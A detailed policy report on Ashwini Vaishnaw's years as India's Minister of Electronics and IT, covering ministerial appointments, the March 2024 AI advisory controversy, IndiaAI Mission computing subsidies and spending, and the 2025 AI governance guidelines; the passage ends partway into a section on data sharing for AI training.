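# Ashwini Vaishnaw as India's Minister of Electronics and IT, 2021 to 2026

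## How Vaishnaw became IT minister and kept the post

Ashwini Vaishnaw is an Indian politician of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. He entered politics late, after careers in the civil service and in business. Since 7 July 2021 he has headed the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the central ministry responsible for AI policy. He also runs the Ministry of Railways, which he took over on the same day, and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which he added in June 2024. *Shri Ashwini Vaishnaw*, a short biography on the website of STPI, a technology-parks body under MeitY, lists all three posts and his seat in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament.

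AI is a small part of what MeitY does. The ministry administers the Information Technology Act of 2000, which governs online platforms, and the data protection law of 2023. It also subsidises electronics and chip factories, oversees the agency that issues Aadhaar identity numbers, and runs much of the government's computing. Vaishnaw's schedule reflects this mix. On 30 January 2026 he chaired a press conference ahead of the India AI Impact Summit. Digital India's *Budget 2026-27 announces the launch of India Semiconductor Mission (ISM) 2.0* (2026) records that two days later he briefed reporters on the annual budget's provisions for electronics, IT and AI.

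### Who holds which power

The officials with authority over AI in MeitY are a cabinet minister, a minister of state, a secretary and the chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's funding programme for AI.

Under the government's rules of business, the cabinet minister in charge of a ministry decides its affairs or directs others how to decide them, except where a matter must go to the Cabinet, one of its committees or the Prime Minister. Vaishnaw can therefore approve voluntary guidelines within his own ministry, but he needs the Cabinet's agreement for a bill or for a programme the size of the IndiaAI Mission. The President formally appoints ministers and allots their portfolios on the Prime Minister's advice, so in practice the Prime Minister chooses.

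A minister of state takes office the same way but, at MeitY, works under the cabinet minister and handles delegated work. India also has ministers of state with "independent charge", who run a ministry with no cabinet minister above them. Neither of Vaishnaw's two ministers of state at MeitY had that status there.

The secretary is the ministry's most senior civil servant, usually an officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the career service that fills most senior government posts. The secretary runs the ministry's administration, advises the minister and answers for the ministry's spending. The appointment needs the approval of the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which consists of the Prime Minister and the home minister, and is not made by the ministry's own minister. The mission's chief executive is also a senior officer whose posting goes through that committee, but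 has the narrower job of running a single programme within the ministry, with the budget the Cabinet has given it.

So the Prime Minister has a hand in all four appointments, which leaves a MeitY minister with very little security in the post. The minister has wide discretion day to day, but the Prime Minister also keeps a claim on policy. Rashtrapati Bhavan's *PRESS COMMUNIQUE* (2024), the notice from the President's office that allotted the current portfolios, lists "All important policy issues" under Modi, along with the ministry that manages the civil service.

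### From the civil service to business

Vaishnaw earned an engineering degree in electronics and communications in Jodhpur in 1991 and a master's in industrial management in 1994 at IIT Kanpur, one of the country's leading technical institutes. That year he joined the IAS, which assigned him to Odisha, a state on the east coast. According to IIT Kanpur's *Mr. Ashwini Vaishnaw*, he served there as collector, the head of the local administration, in the districts of Balasore and Cuttack. According to accounts of those years, he gathered data on the track of the 1999 super cyclone, and the state government used the data in its precautions.

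In 2003 he moved to Delhi as a deputy secretary in the office of Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, also of the BJP, where he worked on a framework for public-private partnerships in infrastructure. After Vajpayee's coalition lost the 2004 election, Vaishnaw stayed with him as private secretary, and his political connections probably date from then. From 2006 to 2008 he was deputy chairman of the Mormugao Port Trust, which ran the main port in Goa.

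Vaishnaw left for the United States in 2008 to take an MBA at the Wharton School. On his return he became managing director of GE Transportation, the American conglomerate's locomotive business, and later a vice president at Siemens, responsible for locomotives and for urban infrastructure strategy. IIT Kanpur's *ASHWINI VAISHNAW*, a tribute to him as an alumnus, notes that he quit the civil service before completing twenty years, forfeiting his retirement benefits. In 2012 he founded two car parts manufacturers in Gujarat, Three Tee Auto Logistics and Vee Gee Auto Components.

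This background prepared him well for the railways ministry but less well for MeitY. He had an electronics degree and some manufacturing experience, which is relevant to the ministry's factory subsidies, but there is no record of him working with software, online platforms or AI before 2019.

### A seat from Odisha

An Indian minister must leave office after six months without a seat in Parliament. Vaishnaw has never won a popular election, so his place in government has depended on a seat in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, which a rival party has twice let him take.

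State legislators elect most members of the Rajya Sabha. In June 2019 three of Odisha's seats were vacant because their holders had won seats in other chambers that spring. The Biju Janata Dal (BJD), the regional party of the chief minister, Naveen Patnaik, had just won 112 of the 147 seats in the state assembly, while the BJP had 23. India's election authorities hold a separate election for each vacancy of this kind, so the BJD's majority was enough to win all three seats, and the BJP could not win any without its support.

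Naveen Patnaik's party put up two candidates, Amar Patnaik and Sasmit Patra, and backed Vaishnaw for the third seat. Vaishnaw joined the BJP roughly a week before he entered Parliament. Nobody else stayed in the race, so all three won without a vote on 28 June. The Quint later described the support behind Vaishnaw as bipartisan.

The press, however, reported surprise and talk of a deal, since the BJD and the BJP had run against each other in state and national elections only weeks earlier. If there was a deal, its terms never became public. The BJD did vote with Modi's government later that year on the status of Kashmir and on the citizenship law, which is consistent with a deal, but it had supported the government on other matters before Vaishnaw was a candidate. A simpler explanation, which does not rule out a deal, is that Vaishnaw had spent nine years as an official in Odisha, more than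 three of them while Patnaik was chief minister.

The arrangement held in 2024, when the seat came up for a full term. This time legislators were to fill three seats in one ballot, and the arithmetic was different. In such an election a candidate needs a quota of votes, which is the number of voters divided by one more than the number of seats, and then rounded up to the next whole number:

147 ÷ (3 + 1) = 36.75, so 37 votes.

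The BJP had won 23 seats in 2019, which left it 14 votes short of electing a member on its own. The BJD had enough votes to take all three seats, according to the news agency report in Udayavani's *Vaishnaw, 2 BJD leaders elected to RS unopposed from Odisha* (2024), but it again named only two candidates. They filed their papers on 13 February, and Vaishnaw filed his on 15 February, the last day allowed. The returning officer declared all three elected on 20 February. Vaishnaw took the oath on 4 April in the new Parliament building, as OrissaPOST's *Sonia Gandhi, Ashwini Vaishnaw, among 14 sworn in as RS members* (2024) reported. His six-year term runs until 2030. Two months after he took the oath, the BJP defeated the BJD in the state election, and it no longer needs Patnaik's help in Odisha.

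During his two years as a backbencher, Vaishnaw sat on the joint parliamentary committee that examined the Personal Data Protection Bill, which the government had introduced in 2019. As minister, he withdrew that bill in 2022 and took a shorter one through Parliament in 2023.

### The reshuffle of July 2021

Modi reshuffled his council of ministers on 7 July 2021, two years into his second term. Fifteen people, Vaishnaw among them, took the oath as cabinet ministers that day (Cabinet Secretariat, 2021). Several were junior ministers being promoted, but Vaishnaw had never been a minister before.

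He received three ministries at once. Rashtrapati Bhavan's *PRESIDENT OF INDIA ALLOCATES PORTFOLIOS AMONG THE MEMBERS OF THE COUNCIL* (2021) lists them as Railways, Communications, and Electronics and Information Technology, with Rajeev Chandrasekhar as minister of state in the last. He took over Railways from Piyush Goyal, who stayed in the Cabinet with Commerce and two other portfolios, and the other two ministries from Ravi Shankar Prasad, who left the government. The Quint reported that Prasad had resigned ahead of the reshuffle, while the agency story in Lokmat Times' *Vaishnaw, Pradhan, Anurag Thakur big gainers in Cabinet revamp* (2021) described him as "axed". Both can be true, since ministers whom a prime minister wants to drop normally resign.

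Prasad left behind an unresolved dispute with the American platforms. In February 2021 the government had issued new rules under the Information Technology Act. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India had three months to appoint three officers resident in the country: one responsible for compliance, one to deal with the police and one to hear users' complaints. Twitter missed the deadline. WhatsApp went to court over a separate requirement that messaging services be able to identify who first sent a message, arguing that this would break its encryption. In late June Twitter locked Prasad out of his account for about an hour over a copyright complaint. Two days before the reshuffle, the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

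Vaishnaw continued his predecessor's policy. On his first full day he told reporters that everyone who lives and works in India has to follow the country's laws. Twitter made the appointments over the next few weeks, and in August the government's lawyers told the court that the company now complied. This was an easy win for him because most of the pressure on Twitter predated his arrival. The ministry's method is relevant to the later AI disputes. It wrote obligations into rules under an existing act, without a new statute, and used the threat of liability to enforce them.

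### June 2024: one ministry out, another in

Modi won a third term in 2024, this time dependent on coalition partners, and his ministers took the oath on 9 June. The Cabinet Secretariat's *LIST OF COUNCIL OF MINISTERS WITH PORTFOLIOS* (2024), dated the next day, shows that Vaishnaw kept Railways and MeitY. Communications went to Jyotiraditya Scindia, and Vaishnaw took over Information and Broadcasting from Anurag Thakur. Outlook India's *Modi 3.0 Cabinet* described the new ministry as an additional duty, though he still held three ministries in total, the same number as before.

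| Ministry | July 2021: cabinet minister and ministers of state | June 2024: cabinet minister and ministers of state |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Vaishnaw; Raosaheb Danve, Darshana Jardosh | Vaishnaw; V. Somanna, Ravneet Singh |
| Electronics and IT | Vaishnaw; Rajeev Chandrasekhar | Vaishnaw; Jitin Prasada |
| Communications | Vaishnaw; Devusinh Chauhan | Scindia; Chandra Sekhar Pemmasani |
| Information and Broadcasting | Thakur; L. Murugan | Vaishnaw; L. Murugan |

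The exchange left Vaishnaw with the same number of ministries but changed his reach over technology. Communications covers telecom networks and spectrum. Information and Broadcasting covers television and film, as well as online news and streaming, because the 2021 rules put it in charge of enforcement for digital publishers and MeitY in charge of enforcement for platforms. Vaishnaw has supervised both since June 2024. For AI, this matters most with synthetic video and audio, which pass easily between platforms and news channels.

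### Too many ministries for one minister?

The complaint that Vaishnaw has too much work has some basis in the official lists of ministers. In 2021 he was one of four cabinet ministers, apart from Modi, with three ministries each. In June 2024 he was the only one, while thirteen of his cabinet colleagues had two and the other sixteen had one. The government could legally have appointed more ministers. The constitution caps the council of ministers at 15 per cent of the lower house, or 81 people, and Modi appointed 72 including himself.

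Vaishnaw's critics focus on his work as railways minister. On 2 June 2023 three trains collided in Balasore, a district he had once administered, and more than 290 people died. Rahul Gandhi of the Congress, the main opposition party, called on Modi to seek Vaishnaw's resignation. Vaishnaw went to the site, asked for an investigation by the federal police and stayed in his job. Another fatal collision followed in West Bengal on 17 June 2024, a week after he also became Minister of Information and Broadcasting. By then, opposition politicians had begun to call him the "reel minister", after the short promotional videos on his social media accounts. On 1 August he replied in the lower house that he and his colleagues worked and did not make reels for show.

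That reply addressed the taunt but not the workload, and neither of the President's notices gives a reason for combining the portfolios. The best defence the government could offer is that Vaishnaw can delegate to the four ministers of state shown under him in its own lists. This is only a partial defence, because all four also serve in a second ministry. Prasada, the one at MeitY, divides his time with Commerce and Industry. There is also a case for continuity, since Vaishnaw has been the minister for AI policy since before ChatGPT was released.

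Train accidents may show that Railways needs a full-time minister, but they cannot show that AI has received too little attention at MeitY. Evidence of that would be MeitY decisions that were delayed because Vaishnaw was busy elsewhere, or that junior ministers and officials made without him.

The next reshuffle could settle the matter. Up to late November 2026, there had been no general reshuffle in Modi's third term. The Cabinet did change in July, when the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned amid protests over leaked examination papers. His ministry went for the time being to Pralhad Joshi, who already had two, according to Gulf News' *Pralhad Joshi takes charge of India's Education Ministry as Dharmendra Pradhan resigns* (2026). Vaishnaw is therefore no longer alone in holding three, but his own duties did not change. PMINDIA, the Prime Minister's official website, still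 listed him with the same three ministries on 25 August, although the list was slow to be updated and still had Pradhan at Education a month after he had resigned.

Speculation about a larger reshuffle has continued since the summer. Kerala Kaumudi's *Union Cabinet reshuffle* (2026) relayed reports that twelve new ministers were likely to join the government. On 19 November, the Hindi newspaper Patrika still described the changes as only a possibility, for the end of the year or early 2027, and cited a review of ministers' performance as one reason for the speculation.

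## The ministers of state: Rajeev Chandrasekhar and Jitin Prasada

Rajeev Chandrasekhar served under Vaishnaw as minister of state at MeitY from July 2021 to June 2024. Jitin Prasada replaced him and still holds the post. Chandrasekhar announced bills, represented India abroad and argued publicly with Google, while Prasada's work on AI appears mainly in written answers to Parliament.

### Chandrasekhar's background

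Unlike Vaishnaw, Chandrasekhar had a career in technology. He earned a master's degree in computer science in Chicago in 1988. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* describes him as a former Intel semiconductor engineer and a telecom billionaire. He returned to India in 1991 and joined BPL, his father-in-law's electronics group. In 1994 he founded BPL Mobile, one of the country's early mobile operators. He sold his stake in the telecom business to the Essar Group for $1.1 billion in 2005 and set up an investment firm, Jupiter Capital, which later invested in television news.

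Chandrasekhar entered the Rajya Sabha in 2006 as an independent from the southern state of Karnataka and joined the BJP in 2018. He and Vaishnaw both sat on the joint committee that examined the 2019 data protection bill. He was also minister of state for skill development, so he too divided his time between MeitY and other duties.

### "User harm" and the Digital India Act

Chandrasekhar's largest project was a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000, but the new law never appeared. In April 2022 he announced that the government would "very shortly" start work on it. He argued in The Quint's *India Is Moving To Replace Decades-Old IT Act* that twenty-two years on the internet was "almost four or five centuries". A year later he was leading the consultation on the draft. The law was to have a chapter on emerging technologies, especially AI, and regulate them through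 the "prism of user harm", as he put it in Business Standard's *DIA to look at guardrails for AI via prism of user harm* (2023).

In Eastern Mirror's *Won't regulate AI, will create guardrails to curb AI user harm*, Chandrasekhar proposed requiring every AI platform to be safe for its users, rather than regulating particular uses. He rejected the approach of the European Union, which was then writing a law that sorts AI systems largely by what people use them for, such as hiring or credit scoring, and attaches duties to the risky uses. A law of the kind he proposed is shorter and goes out of date less quickly, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, and companies may not find out until after they have launched a product.

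In a 2023 presentation to stakeholders, MeitY proposed to focus on high-risk AI systems and put them through a quality-testing framework, according to Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers. That is closer to the European method than Chandrasekhar's remarks suggested.

In the summer of 2023 he spoke of the bill as already drafted, and an undated headline on the government's Digital India website reports his promise that the draft would be out soon. By the end of that year he was telling audiences that the bill would not pass before the 2024 general election. Lawyers then expected a consultation in July 2024, by which time he was out of office. Mandal and Rishikaa had still seen no draft in 2025. The government seems never to have formally dropped the bill, but the act of 2000 remains in force and MeitY still regulates by amending the rules under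 it.

### Representing India abroad

Chandrasekhar had more success abroad. India was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, through which governments share AI research and policy. He represented India in November 2022 when it took over from France as the incoming chair. The partnership held its summit in New Delhi in December 2023, where its 29 members adopted a declaration on safe and trustworthy AI that added agriculture to their priorities. The declaration was not binding, and in July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. India's gain was mainly diplomatic, as the summit gave it practice for the much larger one it hosted in 2026.

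A month before the New Delhi meeting, he spoke for India at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. He was also arguing that an AI industry built by Google, Meta and local companies was not enough for India. "We are determined that we must have our own sovereign AI," he said, in a statement quoted by the AI Now Institute.

### The advisory of March 2024

The best-documented episode of Chandrasekhar's tenure concerned Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist. On 23 February Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the answer violated the rules for intermediaries and several provisions of criminal law. Google replied that Gemini might not always be reliable on current events and politics.

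MeitY was already writing to platforms about AI. After Modi warned the country about deepfakes in November 2023, the ministry held two meetings with the industry and then issued an advisory on 26 December. It mostly reminded platforms of existing rules on prohibited content, as FinTech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* shows. The next advisory, on 1 March 2024, came a week after the dispute with Google and went much further. Chandrasekhar told the news agency ANI that the March advisory was meant to prevent another case like Gemini, according to Business Today's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar issues a 3-point clarification on 'directive'* (2024).

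The letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is two pages long and was signed by an official in the ministry's cyber law group. The important clause allowed companies to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", and only after labelling the output as possibly wrong. A few weeks before a general election, the ministry also told companies to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process. Anything that might serve as a deepfake needed a label or permanent metadata that could identify its first originator, a demand similar to one WhatsApp was already fighting in court. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

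The ministry did not explain which office would grant permission, what evidence it wanted or how long a decision would take. It also did not define "unreliable". Since every large language model sometimes gives wrong answers, a literal reader could conclude that all of them needed permission, including those already in use.

#### The objections

Founders were the first to react, and Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). Others complained that only giant companies could afford the testing and paperwork. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) reported warnings of a new "license-raj", a reference to the industrial permits that India largely abolished in 1991. It also pointed out that Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before, had fabricated many answers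 without attracting the same official attention as Gemini.

Lawyers questioned the ministry's legal power to demand permission. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, could find no law in the advisory's text that would authorise the demand. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, called it arguably an overreach, because the Information Technology Act does not let MeitY license AI models. Tripathy also noted that India had no testing standard or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model was reliable.

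#### Two ministers, two clarifications

On 4 March Chandrasekhar tried to calm the industry with a post on X. He wrote that only "significant platforms" would need permission and startups would not, but he did not define "significant". He described the process as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. In a second post the same day, he blamed the confusion on people who he said ought to know better.

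The exemption helped startups less than it seemed to. Ishan Sharma, the founder of Dubpro.AI, explained in Inc42's *Is India Ready To Foster The GenAI Revolution?* that companies like his build on models such as ChatGPT and Gemini because they cannot afford their own. If a large supplier had to wait for a permit, the startups using its model would have to wait too. The insurance argument was even weaker. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to protect a platform in return for seeking permission, and why startups should go without that protection if it was real.

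On the same day, Vaishnaw explained the advisory differently from his deputy. He told reporters that it was a non-binding request to "test your model before launching", not a "regulatory framework". He defined its scope by sector rather than size: it covered social media platforms but not those working in health care or agriculture, according to The Wire's *Modi Govt Now Says AI Advisory Only Advisory, Not Regulatory Framework* (2024). The 2021 rules define a social media intermediary as a service that mainly lets users interact with one another. A chatbot does not obviously fit that description, so Vaishnaw's version arguably left out the product that had provoked the advisory.

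He still defended the policy in BestMediaInfo's *Not good for society to make untested AI model public* (2024), saying that testing before release was necessary for citizens' safety and the democratic process. He also remarked, without naming Google, that some people had apologised for not testing properly.

#### What the ministry withdrew

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, the day before companies' reports were due. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a law firm's clause-by-clause account, shows that MeitY did ease its requirements, but only to a limited extent.

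| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | None |
| Unlawful content made or shared with AI | Prevent breaches of the content rules and the Information Technology Act | The same, plus all other laws in force |
| Bias, discrimination, threats to elections | Prevent | Prevent |
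| Potential deepfakes | Label or traceable metadata | Label or traceable metadata |

The ministry included neither minister's clarification in the new text, which it again addressed to all intermediaries and platforms. But Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry sent the letter to eight large social media companies. A smaller company that read both documents could reasonably have wondered whether it was covered.

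#### Was it binding?

Most lawyers who wrote about the advisories agreed with Vaishnaw that they were not binding. An Indian ministry can make binding rules only under a power that Parliament has given it, and MeitY had cited none for the permission requirement. AZB & Partners considered the replacement advisory non-binding too, and read its contents as recommendations.

The first letter had encouraged the opposite impression because it contained the word "must", a deadline and a warning about prosecution. BestMediaInfo reported the warning as a threat of criminal action against companies that did not comply, but the ministry had attached it only to breaches of the act and the rules, which were already punishable.

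Tripathy identified the real risk for companies, which was that ignoring the letter might lead them to breach the 2021 rules. Much of the replacement text explained duties that platforms already had under those rules, and a platform that neglects them can lose its safe harbour. This argument works for unlawful content, but not for the permission requirement, which had no basis in the rules. Chandrasekhar's posts could not settle the matter either way because a minister's post on X has no statutory effect.

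The ministry has since tried to make its advisories binding. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026), a notice dated 30 March, proposed a rule requiring intermediaries to "comply with and give effect to" its written advisories or lose safe harbour. The ministry called the change "clarificatory", but there would be little need for the rule if advisories were already binding. As a safeguard, each advisory would have to name its legal basis and be consistent with the act, a test that the letter of 1 March 2024 would have failed.

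### Chandrasekhar after MeitY

Chandrasekhar's term in the Rajya Sabha ended in April 2024, and the BJP ran him for the lower house in Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of Kerala. He lost to Shashi Tharoor of the Congress by about 16,000 votes. Modi could have kept him as a minister for six months without a seat, but left him out of the new ministry formed in June. Chandrasekhar became president of the BJP in Kerala in March 2025, won a seat in the state assembly in the 2026 election and took it up in May. He no longer has a formal role in national AI policy.

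### Jitin Prasada

Prasada is a career politician from Uttar Pradesh with a commerce degree and an MBA. He belonged to the Congress for two decades and was a junior minister in four ministries in succession, including steel and petroleum, under Prime Minister Manmohan Singh. He moved to the BJP in June 2021, served in the state government and won the parliamentary seat of Pilibhit in 2024. He had no experience in the technology business when he joined MeitY.

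Since June 2024 Jitin Prasada has worked under Vaishnaw at MeitY and under Piyush Goyal at Commerce and Industry, which handles trade negotiations and industrial policy. He was still answering questions for MeitY in Parliament at the end of July 2026, and no general reshuffle had followed by late November.

Those answers are the clearest evidence of what he does on AI. Members of Parliament submit questions in advance, officials draft the replies and a minister gives them in his own name, so the answers show the ministry's position more than Prasada's opinions. On 29 July 2026 a member asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and whether the government would issue guidelines to separate systems that pass on other people's content from those that generate their own. This matters to AI companies because only an intermediary can claim safe harbour. Prasada replied that a chatbot's status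 "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions the system performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He did not commit the government to any guidelines.

Prasada's reply was more cautious than Chandrasekhar's reaction to Gemini in 2024, when Chandrasekhar assumed that the intermediary rules applied to a chatbot and accused Google of breaking them. Prasada's position is legally sounder, because an intermediary is defined as handling data for somebody else and a chatbot composes its own text, but his reply left companies as uncertain as they had been two years earlier.

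The same reply shows how part of the 2024 advisory became law. Under amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026, platforms must label permissible AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata to it, or lose safe harbour. MeitY had asked for much the same thing in both letters of March 2024, but this time it used its power to make rules.

A day later, in answer to a question about AI and cyberattacks, Prasada acknowledged that AI could automate reconnaissance, help attackers exploit software flaws faster and make fraudulent messages more convincing in many languages. He then listed the responses of CERT-In, the national agency for computer security incidents. ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) mentions AI systems that detect malicious domains, exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, and a certification programme for security professionals.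 The figures measure activity, so we can infer little from them about whether Indian networks have become harder to attack.

Prasada is less visible on AI than Chandrasekhar, but visibility is a poor guide to their influence. Chandrasekhar's bill never reached Parliament, and his permit scheme lasted two weeks. The binding rules on labelling came during Prasada's tenure, though nothing in the record shows that he shaped them. Vaishnaw's own role may have changed more. In 2022 and 2023, Chandrasekhar made the announcements about the Digital India Act. When MeitY promised a consultation paper on AI in October 2026, Vaishnaw announced it himself, and the ministry had still not released it in early December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

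## The officials who run AI policy: S. Krishnan, Abhishek Singh and Saurabh Vijay

Below the ministers, three IAS officers have done the most to turn AI policy into programmes. S. Krishnan has been MeitY's secretary since September 2023. Abhishek Singh led the IndiaAI Mission until the end of March 2026, and Saurabh Vijay took over in June. The mission's largest item, a scheme that gives Indian startups and researchers subsidised computing power, shows how a decision passes from the Cabinet to these officials.

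### From the Cabinet to an hour of computing

The Cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024, six days after MeitY told companies to seek permission for untested models. The budget was Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, or roughly $1.25 billion (a crore is ten million). *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the breakdown.

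| Component | Rs crore | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | At least 10,000 processors for AI |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | Indian AI models |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | Capital for AI startups |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | Degrees and training labs |
| Application development | 689.05 | AI tools for public problems |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | Public data in usable form |
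| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | Safety tools and guidelines |
| Overheads | 102.69 | Administration and contingencies |

Cabinet approval caps the mission's spending but doesn't release any money. Each year MeitY has to get an allocation from the finance ministry, and Parliament votes on it. The mission's chief executive then spends the money through the Digital India Corporation, a non-profit company under MeitY that, according to Chartered Secretary (2026), implements IndiaAI.

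The mission invites data centre companies to bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run AI models, rather than buying most of the processors itself. The lowest bid sets the rate, and other bidders can join the scheme by matching it. Startups, universities and public bodies then apply for time, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for those it approves.

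In the first round of bidding, ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, most of them Nvidia H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about Rs 115 an hour. The government has advertised an average price to users of about Rs 65 an hour, or less than a dollar.

By the time Singh left, the mission had contracted for more than 38,000 GPUs, nearly four times the Cabinet's target. At the February 2026 summit the government promised another 20,000 within weeks, but in October officials were still describing a bidding round for 10,000. The exact number of suppliers is uncertain. Business Standard counted 14 in October, while ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that Jitin Prasada had told Parliament in August that there were 15.

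#### Too few users

The amount of computing time sanctioned is a better measure of success than the number of chips. According to the same reply from Prasada, the mission had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for them, about ten days' work for 38,000 GPUs running day and night. Actual use may be a good deal higher, since Prasada listed the developers of large Indian models separately and the total may not include their computing time. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

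The suppliers therefore asked to sell their spare capacity abroad, and the government agreed. Suppliers will have to charge foreign customers more, because the price in India depends on the subsidy. Under new terms for the latest round, MeitY will buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies in advance and allocate it as applicants come forward.

This protects the suppliers but moves the risk of weak demand to the taxpayer. If the government paid Rs 115 an hour for each of 10,000 GPUs, for every hour of five years, it would spend about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Cabinet set aside for computing for the whole mission. MeitY must be planning to pay less, buy fewer hours or ask for more money.

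The scheme has produced more results in models. The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, whose developers keep the intellectual property. One developer, the startup Sarvam AI, has released a model with 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which meets the mission's target of at least 100 billion. The mission has also ordered its own large computer for a government data centre in Delhi.

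#### Budgets and actual spending

The mission has spent far less than the headline figure. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published the figures in March 2026 in its review of MeitY's budget.

| Rs crore | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | 2026-27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY's request | 551.75 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Original budget | 551.75 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Revised budget | 173 | 800 | – |
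| Actual spending | 19.24 | 256.86 (to 31 December) | – |

The IndiaAI Mission spent about Rs 276 crore in its first 22 months, less than 3 per cent of its five-year total. By 9 February 2026 it had received Rs 400.94 crore, according to the website veda.ng, which cites a ministry reply to the Rajya Sabha.

The committee criticised MeitY for failing to persuade the finance ministry to give it enough money. This criticism is misplaced for AI, because the mission could not spend the money it had. The finance ministry had cut MeitY's allocation during 2025-26 because spending was low in the first half of the year, and the committee named the mission as one of the causes.

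Part of the shortfall follows from the design of the computing scheme. The suppliers pay for the hardware, and the government owes its share of the bill only when somebody uses it. A low bill could reflect cheap bids, which would be good news, but the official's remark in October points to idle chips instead.

### S. Krishnan, the secretary

Krishnan was born in 1967, studied at St. Stephen's College in Delhi and joined the IAS in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. From 2020 he ran the state's industries department, which tries to attract manufacturers, and he had earlier headed its infrastructure board. That experience suited a ministry that spends most of its budget on electronics and chips. His appointment to MeitY was reported on 1 September 2023 and he took charge on 11 September, though some accounts date his term from August. He was still secretary at the end of October 2026. IAS officers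 normally retire at 60, and he turns 60 in June 2027.

#### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The main policy document of Krishnan's tenure is the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Confusion about the date comes partly from the government, since a later Press Information Bureau backgrounder describes the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", which was three months later.

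A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, drafted the text. It substantially revised a framework that a group under Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, had released for consultation in January 2025 (LexisNexis, *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach*, 2025). Krishnan's ministry commissioned the work, and he presented the result with Sood and Singh.

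The guidelines rest on seven principles, or "sutras": trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, "understandable by design", and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most governments would accept six of these, but not all would accept the third, under which officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other considerations are equal. The recommendations cover six areas, which BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines* lists as infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. They include a national database of AI incidents and voluntary commitments by companies, but no new law.

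Krishnan defended that omission at the launch. "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible," he said, according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. There is a good case for this, because fraud and impersonation are already crimes whether or not the culprit uses AI, and MeitY can amend its rules much faster than Parliament can pass a bill. But the Information Technology Act long predates today's chatbots, and Prasada's answer in July showed that the ministry cannot say in general whether its rules on intermediaries apply to them.

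#### The new committees

The guidelines call for a governance group of senior officials, an expert committee to advise it, and the AI Safety Institute, which already existed. MeitY set up the governance group on 13 April 2026 under the longer name AI Governance and Economic Group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026).

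Vaishnaw chairs the group, which is supposed to coordinate AI policy across ministries and regulators. Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* lists the other members, who include Sood and the chief economic adviser, along with the head of the government's planning body, three secretaries from other departments and a representative of the national security staff. Krishnan, as convener, calls the meetings.

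No regulator has a seat. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the central bank, the securities and telecoms regulators, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board are missing. This is a serious gap because India has chosen to rely on existing laws, and these bodies enforce many of them.

Krishnan also chairs the expert committee, on which the software and hardware industry associations have seats, and convenes the body that the committee advises. This should make coordination quick, but it leaves few openings for experts who disagree with MeitY.

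#### Sharing data without handing it over

On 31 October 2026 Krishnan launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. MeitY prepared the handbook with iSPIRT, a software industry think tank. The aim is to let startups and researchers train models on records from hospitals, banks and public agencies (Abrar, 2026, *India's DEPA Framework*).

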